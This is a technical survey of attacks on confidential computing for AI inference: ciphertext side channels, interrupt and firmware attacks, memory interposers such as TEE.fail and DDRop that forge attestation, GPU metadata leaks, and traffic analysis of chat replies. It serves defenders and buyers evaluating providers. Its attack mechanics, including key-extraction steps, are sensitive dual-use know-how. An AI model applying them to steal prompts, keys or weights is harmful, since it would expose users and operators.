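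Neural networks are vulnerable for a similar reason. Many use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If the program writes a zero into memory that already contained zeros, the ciphertext stays the same, so the host learns which results were zero. Researchers had considered neural networks safe from side channels because, apart from programs that skip weights, they perform the same sequence of operations on every input.

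Yuan and colleagues trained one model to convert the pattern of repeats in such a record into a rough image and another to fill in what was missing. The attacker prepares by sending their own images to the service, and does not need to know the network's structure or weights. One test targeted a network that diagnoses 14 diseases from chest X-rays, and the attacker had examples of only seven of those diseases. With the widely used PyTorch software, the network gave the recovered X-ray the same diagnosis as the original in 77.1% of cases, against about 7% by chance. In a harder test, the recovered X-ray resembled its original more closely than 99 others with the same diagnosis in 63.9% of cases, against 1% by chance.

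For most of the networks in those results, the researchers recorded memory writes with an instrumentation program because the real attack tool did not run with AMD's current firmware. They report that recovery still worked well when they discarded 63 of every 64 writes, so the writes a real attacker would miss may not matter much. The second model also adds plausible detail, so a convincing X-ray could show something that was not in the patient's chest.

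*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that targets a model's weights. It trains a network to turn a record of ciphertext repeats into weights for a substitute model that performs the same task, rather than recovering the original weights. For two-class tasks, the attacker needs to observe only one run of the victim model and sends it no queries. On X-ray classification, the original model was right 90–95% of the time and the substitute 86–89%. Across all tasks in the main tests, the substitutes' accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%, except for one with too few layers, which reached 68–73% on a ten-class problem.

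HyperTheft is a threat to small classifiers, such as one a hospital might use. The substitute models it produced had only a handful of layers and chose between two or ten categories, so it gives little reason to think an attacker could copy a large language model, which is valuable because it can do thousands of different tasks. Both attacks also depend on intermediate results passing through the CPU's memory, so keeping the computation on a GPU removes most of what an attacker could observe.

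### Moving pages to compare them

In the attacks described so far, the host has to wait for the guest to write the same value twice. Two attacks from 2025 avoid that wait by using a legitimate hypervisor function that moves guest pages to defragment memory. The host asks the AMD Secure Processor to move a page to an address of the host's choice, and the hardware re-encrypts the page with the tweak for that address, which lets the host choose the tweak.

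Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, used this to test guesses about secrets in the guest's memory. The host sends the guest a guess, for example over the network, and moves the page containing it to a location where the host can compare the guess's ciphertext with the secret's. If the two match, the guess was right. Guessing an unknown 16-byte block all at once is infeasible because it would take about 2^127 attempts on average. But some programs copy data one byte at a time. If the host knows the rest of the block, each new byte has only 256 possibilities, so 16 bytes take at most 4,096 guesses. The researchers recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website.

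In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues identified encrypted zeros without guessing. They moved thousands of pages, one after another, to the same location and counted which ciphertext appeared most often in each position. Zero is by far the most common value in memory, so the most frequent ciphertext is almost certainly an encrypted zero. Sampling 4,096 pages out of every million took about eight seconds. The host could then locate the zeros on any page it moved there, even one the guest had written long before the attack began.

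They tested this on a 13-billion-parameter ReLU version of Llama 2 running in PowerInfer, the weight-skipping program that SparSEEty also attacked. The prompts asked for the coordinates of a named place. Each encrypted block holds four of the model's intermediate values, so the attacker sees only whether all four are zero. They simulated what the attacker would see and trained a simple statistical model to predict the place's latitude and longitude from it. On 7,917 test prompts, the predictions explained 80% of the variation in location, compared with about 90% in earlier work by others who had full access to the internal values of an ordinary model. The attack recovers far less than TDXRay and SparSEEty do. It reveals roughly where in the world a place is, often no more than its continent, but not the text of the prompt.

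AMD published an update in May 2025 that restricts page moves. Schlüter and colleagues report that AMD described it as a new feature and not as a response to their work, although it limits the attack. The restriction also makes it harder for cloud operators to rearrange memory or change how much a guest has.

### What ciphertext hiding stops

AMD's more general remedy is ciphertext hiding. When it is on, a host that reads a guest's private page gets a constant value instead of the ciphertext, according to a kernel message archived by Openwall (2025). With no ciphertext to compare, the host can't use any of the attacks described so far, from CipherLeaks to Relocate-Vote. TDX has always blocked such reads, so Intel's customers don't have to request this protection.

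On AMD, the protection requires a fifth-generation EPYC processor or newer and memory that supports an optional DDR5 mode, according to Yan and colleagues. The operator also has to enable the feature, and the code that Kalra contributed to *KVM*, the hypervisor built into Linux, leaves it off by default. The customer should make it a condition of launch, because otherwise the host could start the guest without it. Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether the feature is active, so a client can check before sending a prompt.

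Yan and colleagues surveyed Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025 and found no SEV-SNP service with ciphertext hiding. The three companies were using third- and fourth-generation processors, and none let customers request the feature. Schlüter and colleagues could not enable it even on their own fifth-generation chips, because the hardware, firmware or BIOS did not support it. Newer servers have since become available, but customers should check the attestation report for the feature rather than rely on the processor's name alone.

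Ciphertext hiding limits what the host's software can read. The bytes in the memory modules still repeat, and AMD acknowledges in its guidance on ciphertext visibility that someone monitoring the wires between processor and memory could exploit this. Page faults and cache activity also remain visible, so a tokenizer still leaks information through them. Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026), in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, argue that countermeasures to date have left the root cause in place. Memory encryption gave up counters and nonces to gain speed and save space.

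### Attacks that change what the guest does

A host that reads memory indirectly gets only fragments, but one that takes control of the guest's operating system can obtain everything the guest handles, including prompts, answers and any weights that pass through it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever code runs inside the guest. These attacks therefore threaten a large language model as much as a small classifier.

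Heckler, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, sends false interrupts to the guest. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current work and run a handler for an event, such as the arrival of network data. The hypervisor has to deliver interrupts because it manages the guest's devices. But some Linux handlers are meant to serve requests from programs inside the guest, and they change a program's registers when they run. By sending a false interrupt at the right moment, the host can change the result of a calculation, such as a password check, without reading or writing any private memory. The attack worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

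WeSee, from the same group and year, abuses an exception specific to AMD. The processor raises this exception inside the guest when the guest needs the host's help with an operation. As Asad and colleagues describe, the guest's handler then places the necessary information in a page it shares with the hypervisor. In WeSee, the host triggers the exception when the guest has not requested help. The handler treats the exception as genuine and either copies a register's contents to the host or accepts a value from the host. Repeating this lets the host read and write the guest kernel's memory. Linux developers responded by having the handler check that the interrupted instruction matches the supposed request.

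BadAML (2025) exploits a convention from ordinary PCs, in which firmware gives the operating system tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs in a language called AML, which the kernel runs with its own privileges. In a virtual machine the host can supply the tables, so a hostile host can include a program that rewrites the guest's memory from within. A guest can defend against this by barring AML programs from private memory, or by accepting only tables that its attestation covers.

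StackWarp (2026) is a flaw in the stack engine of AMD's processors. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses on a stack, and the stack engine speeds up changes to the stack pointer, the register that marks the current position. On processors with simultaneous multithreading, two threads share one core, so the host can run its own thread beside the guest's. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that an undocumented control bit then lets the host shift the guest's stack pointer. The guest continues with the wrong values or returns to the wrong place in its code. The abstract of *StackWarp* lists four complete attacks, including recovering a private RSA key and bypassing a password login, and reports that the flaw was present even on fully patched Zen 5 chips. AMD has since issued a microcode update.

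The remaining two attacks happen before any guest starts. The AMD Secure Processor first has to create the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of page ownership, and the table's own memory isn't protected until that setup is finished. RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap during setup when the host's processor cores could still write to the table. Corrupting a single entry was enough to undermine the guarantees that depend on the table. AMD closed the gap with new firmware.

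Fabricked (2026) attacked the same table in a different way. Inside an AMD server chip, an interconnect called Infinity Fabric carries memory requests between the cores, the Secure Processor and the memory controllers. The motherboard's firmware, which a hostile host can replace, configures some of the routes at boot. If the firmware configures them wrongly, the Secure Processor's writes never reach the table, but the set-up finishes as though they had. The host can then read and change memory that should belong to the guest.

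| Attack | Year | Access needed | Property broken | Response | Patched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherLeaks | 2021 | Hypervisor, reading ciphertext | Confidentiality | Randomised register saves | Registers only, from third-generation EPYC |
| HyperTheft, CipherSteal | 2024–25 | Hypervisor, reading ciphertext | Confidentiality | Ciphertext hiding | Only where hiding is on |
| Heckler | 2024 | Hypervisor, injecting interrupts | Integrity | Changes to Linux | Yes, in updated guests |
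| WeSee | 2024 | Hypervisor, injecting exceptions | Integrity and confidentiality | Changes to Linux | Yes, in updated guests |
| Heracles, Relocate-Vote | 2025 | Hypervisor, moving pages and reading ciphertext | Confidentiality | Limits on page moves; ciphertext hiding | Only where one of these is on |
| BadAML | 2025 | Control of the guest's firmware tables | Integrity and confidentiality | Defences in guest software | Depends on the guest image |
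| RMPocalypse | 2025 | Hypervisor, during set-up | Integrity and confidentiality | Firmware update | Yes, once installed |
| StackWarp | 2026 | Hypervisor, on a shared core | Integrity | Microcode update | Yes, once installed |
| Fabricked | 2026 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Integrity and confidentiality | Firmware update | Yes, once installed |

None of these attacks requires opening the server. Most of them target AMD, but that is only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because AMD's technology has been on the market longer and has attracted more research. Intel's TDX does block the ciphertext attacks outright, but it has failed in other ways, such as the two defeats of its defence against single-stepping.

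### A maturing technology or an unworkable boundary

One argument that confidential computing is maturing comes from AMD's history. The first version of SEV left the guest's registers exposed. The second encrypted them but let the host replay or rearrange memory, and SEV-SNP closed that gap. Several of the newer flaws needed only a small correction, such as an extra check in a Linux handler, and the vendors could deliver most of the fixes to servers already in use. Ordinary virtual machines had no similar series of breaks and fixes because their hypervisors could always read everything, and compared with that, a flaw that takes a research team months to find is an improvement.

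The pattern of the flaws supports a gloomier view. They turned up in register saves, interrupts, exceptions, page moves, firmware tables, a stack accelerator and the chip's internal wiring. In nearly every case the host misused a power it has for good reasons, and designers cannot simply remove all those powers. RMPocalypse and Fabricked defeated the same start-up step by different means, so fixing the flaw behind the first attack did not make the step safe. StackWarp was found through a systematic search of the processor's control registers, including undocumented ones, whose risk customers cannot assess.

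AMD published its limits on page moves about four months after researchers reported Heracles and Relocate-Vote, but fixing the underlying weakness has taken much longer. CipherLeaks appeared in 2021, the specification for ciphertext hiding followed in September 2023, and Linux developers were still preparing support for hosts in September 2025. Ciphertext hiding also requires a new processor, so many servers will never have it.

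A customer who insists on current firmware, a recent guest kernel and ciphertext hiding is safe from nearly every attack in the table, so the optimistic reading is right about individual bugs. The pessimistic reading is the better guide for planning, because new ways for a host to break into its guests have appeared every year since 2024, and nothing suggests that Fabricked was the last. A company protecting something that must stay secret for years, such as valuable model weights, should assume that a determined host administrator will eventually have a working attack.

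That administrator would still have to replace the hypervisor or the motherboard's firmware, or at least load unusual code into them. An operator that requires two people to approve such changes, and keeps logs that the administrator can't edit, has a fair chance of noticing. The customer sees none of this and depends on attestation to learn which firmware the machine runs. Attestation can also fail on older chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of third-generation EPYC processors, which would let a host with outdated firmware pass as fully patched.

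## Attacks by someone who can touch the server

TDX and AMD's ciphertext hiding stop the host's software from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but the encrypted bytes still travel over wires between the processor and the memory modules. Someone who can open the server can record those bytes and alter what the memory stores. The page-ownership checks in SEV-SNP and TDX don't prevent this, because the processor does them before a request leaves the chip.

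The most obvious attacker is a technician in the data centre. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) adds contractors with access to the racks, attackers who tamper with hardware in transit or during installation, and authorities that compel an operator to let them in. A supply-chain attacker never has to enter the building, and a coerced operator controls the guards and cameras that would catch anyone else.

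### What the memory wires reveal

An interposer captures both the addresses the processor requests and the data stored there, and server processors encrypt only the data. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) used the addresses to attack programs running under Intel's SGX. One target was the spell-checker Hunspell, which looks words up in a dictionary much as a tokenizer does. A single run leaked most of the sensitive data. They could not see every access, because a request reaches the wires only when the processor's caches don't already hold the data. They didn't test a language model, but an unprotected tokenizer would probably leak prompts in the same way.

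The encrypted data also reveal information, because equal values still look the same when encrypted, as in the "yes" and "no" example above. An attacker with an interposer can therefore use the ciphertext side channel even on machines where software can no longer exploit it.

Intel's SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, because it varied the encryption with every write. It also detected when an attacker replaced current data with an older copy. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped both safeguards when it redesigned the encryption for servers with up to a terabyte of protected memory.

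### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

In BadRAM (2024), the attacker changes a memory module's record of its own size so that the module appears larger than it is. This requires no device on the wires. Two addresses then lead to the same physical location, and the attacker reads and writes through the one the processor doesn't guard. A press report reposted as Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains how this defeated attestation on SEV-SNP. The attacker replaced the measurement of a backdoored guest with that of a genuine one, so the backdoored guest passed as genuine.

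Intel's TDX and server version of SGX already checked for such duplicate addresses at start-up, according to *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own account. SEV-SNP had no such check until AMD fixed the problem in software.

In 2025 part of the same team got past the start-up checks with Battering RAM, an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work. The device behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects addresses when the attacker switches it on. It worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5, and affected both SGX and SEV-SNP. On SGX it let the attacker freely read and write protected memory.

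WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published at about the same time, only observed memory traffic. It also targeted DDR4 servers, and it recovered the key that SGX uses to sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as pointing out that anyone with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

Neither attack touched TDX, and a provider with newer servers could still hope that DDR5 was too fast for cheap equipment.

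### TEE.fail

In October 2025 the WireTap team disclosed an attack on DDR5 memory, which *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The team tapped server memory for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple tools. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The team tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and AMD EPYC servers with Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected.

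The device watched only one memory channel, but a TDX server has at least 16, so the researchers used their control of the host to place the data they wanted on that channel and to pause the victim at the right moments. The attack therefore needs a host administrator's privileges as well as a technician's physical access. If a company keeps these two jobs separate, an attacker must recruit two people, or break into the host's software as well as the building.

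On Intel machines, the target was a small Intel-signed program that holds a key Intel has certified for that processor. Every TDX and SGX attestation from the machine depends on this key. The program signs with ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number k for each signature and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, the program first computes a table of multiples of that point. It then works through k a few bits at a time, copying the matching table entry into its working memory at each step.

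The program carries out the same steps whatever k is, but the ciphertext of the copied entry depends on which entry it was. The researchers compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table and matched each copy against it. Each match revealed a few bits of k. If a program processes four bits of k at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

Knowing k is enough to find the private key d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

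s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant of the curve. Rearranging gives

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Everything on the right is public except k, so the researchers only needed to observe one signature. They took the key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign valid-looking TDX and SGX reports on any computer, including one with no protection.

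They then tried this on Phala Network's dstack, a confidential AI toolkit that runs applications in TDX guests, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode if needed. A GPU produces its own attestation, but the client relies on the confidential virtual machine to show that the GPU belongs to the machine the client is talking to. The researchers forged the virtual machine's report and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer, so they did not have to break the GPU's encryption or read its memory. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a chat front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. The machine's operator could have read any prompt typed into that front end.

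The result on AMD was narrower. With ciphertext hiding available, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a SEV-SNP guest. These keys belonged to the guest's own software and were not AMD's attestation keys. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, so a memory tap can reach them. Still, an inference service on an AMD server also keeps keys in its guest, and the one that decrypts users' prompts would be a natural target.

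Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs under SGX, gives every participating server the same master key. The researchers tapped one server and obtained a private key that led them to the master key, which exposed the secrets of the whole network. They did not need to forge an attestation. An inference provider that shares one decryption key among all its servers would run the same risk.

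### DDRop

TEE.fail used bulky equipment, and the researchers had to slow the memory down for it to keep up, which a watchful operator might notice. DDRop, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, removes both problems. Its interposer is a small board that costs under $200, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. After that single visit, the attacker does everything else in software.

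DDRop makes selected writes disappear, so the memory keeps its old contents. The old data still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot tell that they are out of date. Security engineers call the missing guarantee freshness. Intel's white paper on TDX had excluded this weakness, the replay of old data. Fortanix, a confidential-computing company, had also described a possible replay attack on SGX to Intel before anyone demonstrated one on DDR5.

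On TDX, the researchers interfered with the setup of a new page table. The TDX module normally clears the table's memory first, but when the interposer drops those writes, the module uses entries that the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker's own guest can then reach any address in the server's memory.

They used this in two ways. The first was to switch a victim's guest into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory in plain text. The attacker's guest has a different encryption key, so whatever it writes into the victim's settings turns into random bits. Since one bit controls debug mode, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The attacker then copies the memory and restores the original settings, and the victim's attestation looks normal throughout.

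In the second attack, the attacker starts a guest that contains a backdoor and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a trusted guest. The hardware signs the false measurement, so the attacker gets a genuine signature without stealing a key.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks the first attack because it detects data written under another guest's key. It does not block the second, because the attacker changes only their own guest. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system in this way, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

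| Attack | Disclosed | Demonstrated on | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Low | A guest with a back door passes attestation |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD guest |
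| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $200 | On TDX, guest memory and a forged measurement |

### Whether physical attacks belong in scope

Intel and AMD still treat physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD "does not plan to provide mitigations" for TEE.fail. Intel declined to assign CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, to WireTap and Battering RAM, so customers who check servers against that catalogue will not find either attack.

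The vendors have a reasonable case. Intel said in 2021 that its server encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against replay when the attacker has physical access. It accepted those limits to encrypt far more memory. Data centres also have guards, and few customers would want to pay for a second defence against people the guards already keep out.

Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes it as a way to keep the provider from seeing what it computes for its customers. But the provider owns the building and employs the guards, so it has physical access to the servers. With physical attacks excluded, customers are protected from an administrator who cannot enter the server room, but they must still trust the provider.

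Designers who build on these chips disagree about what protection they provide. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential virtual machines, treats the physical host as trusted, so it excludes attackers with sustained physical access. It lists TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM among the attacks it does not address. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, includes memory probing among the attacks it should withstand but excludes side channels. TEE.fail is a side-channel attack carried out by probing memory, so it fits both categories. A customer should ask a provider about these attacks by name.

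How much this matters in practice depends on whether the attacker taps the real server or imitates one.

Tapping the real server is hard to do unnoticed. An attacker has to open a particular machine in a guarded building, probably take it out of service, and control its host software. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue that a large cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack. This argument is plausible for the company as a whole, but less reassuring about a bribed technician, who doesn't bear the company's losses, or a court order, which the company may have to obey in secret.

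The attacker also has to tap the machine that serves the person they are after. Suppose a service assigns each request at random to one of M servers, and the attacker has tapped t of them. The chance that at least one of a user's q requests reaches a tapped server is

1 − (1 − t/M)^q

If one server in a thousand is tapped, a single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching it, but someone who sends 500 requests has a 39% chance of exposing at least one. Assigning requests to servers at random therefore makes a particular conversation hard to capture, but protects frequent users less. It gives no protection if an insider can steer requests to the tapped server, which Apple tries to prevent in its design.

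An attacker can avoid the data center's guards by imitating a server. They can buy a server of the right model, extract its attestation key at home and use it to make an unprotected machine pass attestation. They must then route users' traffic to that machine, which would be hard for an outsider but might not be for an employee who controls the inference company's gateway. The risk is greatest in networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation, as many blockchain projects do, because the attacker can join them directly.

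### Remedies and what they cost

The most complete remedy is to restore the counters that SGX used on personal computers. The processor would keep a counter for each piece of memory and mix it into the encryption, so that equal values would no longer produce equal ciphertext. With an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte line, a server with a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes for the counters.

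Counters alone would not provide freshness, because an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. The processor would need to protect the counters with a tree of further counters and keep the top of the tree inside the chip. If each entry in the tree covered eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory would need eight levels and a terabyte would need twelve. The processor can cache part of the tree, but when it needs a part that isn't cached, one read from memory becomes several.

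None of this can be applied to existing servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption through a microcode update. They expect memory taps to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are in its Versal line, not the EPYC line used in cloud servers.

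Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as a partial remedy on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It is worth switching on because it helps against duplicate addresses and part of DDRop. But it only detects changes, so an attacker who reads ciphertexts without altering them can still compare them.

The remaining defense is physical security. An operator can lock the racks, require two people for any repair, inspect memory modules on delivery and investigate every unexplained restart, but a remote customer cannot check any of these measures. They matter more since DDRop, because an attacker now needs only a brief visit.

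An ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is, but a customer may be able to check who owns the machine. Several schemes allow this, mostly by having an organisation vouch for the identity number of each processor it owns. The client then checks that the number in the attestation is on the organisation's list.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only; intended for cloud providers |
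| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of it | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for each signed statement |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the machine |
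| TEE Anchor (Sakurai) | Any organisation | About 5 milliseconds for each check on SGX or TDX |

The delays are small enough that a provider could run such a check whenever a client connects. The check would stop an attacker who has tapped a server at home, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's processor, which is not on the list.

It would not stop an attacker inside a listed data centre, and Sakurai leaves that case, along with supply-chain tampering, to the organisation. A key stolen from a listed TDX server is especially dangerous because the attacker can use it to vouch for a machine anywhere, while the client still sees a listed processor. Resetting a server's keys on installation protects against keys stolen before delivery. If a key is stolen later, the organisation must discover the theft before it can remove the processor from its list, and an attacker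 who needed only a few minutes with the server may have left little evidence.

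## What GPUs, shared serving software and network traffic reveal

The interposers used to attack server memory do not fit a GPU, whose memory is inside the chip package. But the host can watch the PCIe traffic that carries prompts and commands to the GPU, and many other people can watch the network traffic that carries replies out of the service.

### How a GPU joins the protected boundary

NVIDIA has published only outlines of its confidential mode, and much of the software is closed-source. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how the mode works by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting calls to the closed parts and reading NVIDIA's patents. They tested a Hopper-generation H100 attached to an SEV-SNP guest.

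The NVIDIA driver runs inside the CVM, so the client has to trust it. It brings up the GPU in five steps:

1. The driver sends the GPU its firmware, and a small processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures before running it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic in different directions.
3. The GPU raises a firewall. This hides most of its control registers from the host and blocks the host from the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
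4. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration, using a key derived from a secret burned into the chip. A verifier in the CVM compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates.
5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

Even then, the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory. Software in the CVM therefore encrypts each prompt and copies the ciphertext into a staging buffer that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Unlike server memory encryption, this exchange uses a counter that both sides advance with every message, so the host cannot replay an old message and equal prompts do not produce equal ciphertext.

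The H100 does not encrypt its protected memory region, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The firewall keeps the host out, but someone who opened the chip package and probed the memory could read the data. Gu and colleagues leave this attack out of scope because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The main change in the next generation, Blackwell, concerns these links.

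| Data | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | The same |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted, for the sake of speed | Encrypted |
| In GPU memory | Not encrypted | Unclear |

*Confidential LLM Inference* also describes Blackwell's GPU memory as encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) do the same in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, but their detailed list of what the confidential mode encrypts includes only data copies, commands and NVLink traffic. A customer who needs memory encryption should ask NVIDIA to confirm it. Hardware encryption of the PCIe link could make staging buffers unnecessary once it is available. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still uses the buffers on both generations.

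The confidential mode slows inference only slightly if the operator configures it well. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same Blackwell server with the protection on and off. Inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput in a good configuration and 30–40% in a bad one. The difference comes mostly from the encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a synthetic test that issued 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands into one cut the slowdown to 4%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

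### What the host can see of the GPU's work

Gu and colleagues read all of the H100's control registers, about 4.2 million locations, from the host. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and NVIDIA does not document what they contain.

The researchers also examined six paths by which the confidential virtual machine and GPU exchange data, and found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents but often leaves metadata exposed. The host can't read a command to the GPU's control processor, but it can read the header and see when the driver issues commands. It can also change the pointers that mark the next command, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The host can estimate a transfer's size from how long it takes. When the GPU erases memory, the host can read the erase commands and tamper with the signal that reports completion.

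None of this exposed a prompt or any weights. However, prompts and weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on its GPUs, and Gu and colleagues had to mark the security of that path as unknown. They checked the surrounding systems more thoroughly. They also did not test Blackwell, the GPU generation that NVIDIA supplies for Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud.

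NVIDIA excludes side channels from its threat model, although it switches off the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit them. *PAGE404* (2026) describes one such channel in the Grace Hopper GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Operators can split the GPU into partitions for different tenants, but all partitions share the hardware counters used to decide which pages to move from CPU memory to GPU memory. A tenant in one partition could use these counters to identify the language model running in another and measure the length of its inputs and outputs, without controlling the host. Encrypting the pages would probably not help, because the counters record only accesses. A provider can avoid the attack by giving each confidential service a whole GPU, but a small model would leave some of that GPU's capacity idle.

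### Packet sizes and timing

Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length. Suppose a service sends one token per packet, with 100 bytes of overhead. The reply "The biopsy was benign" crosses the network as packets of 103, 107, 104 and 107 bytes. If the last word were "malignant", the last packet would be 110 bytes.

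Anyone who carries the traffic, including the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider, a government and the host, can record these sizes and the gaps between packets. A CVM doesn't prevent this, even when the encryption runs all the way into the guest, because the packets still have to leave the guest.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether such a recording reveals a conversation's topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, then sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 versions of the question withheld from training.

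The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic in mostly ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic, an eavesdropper could catch 5–20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. There is too little data to support this projection. A classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 ordinary questions could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the eavesdropper would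 have at most a 20% chance of catching the one conversation on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or also urge caution about the projection, but they found that the attack improves with more training data.

They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger packets |
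| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent steps |
| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Several other providers declined to act or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. *NetEcho* (2025) examines the defences in seven kinds of deployment and reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting recovery of both prompts and replies with an average success rate of 95%. Given that disagreement, providers should treat random padding as a stopgap.

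Traffic can reveal more than one chosen topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time. It also distinguished between six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. When several AI agents worked on a task together, it distinguished between ten kinds of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The classifier would do worse on real traffic, which is more varied, because it only had to choose between categories it already knew and each kind of request had just ten prompts.

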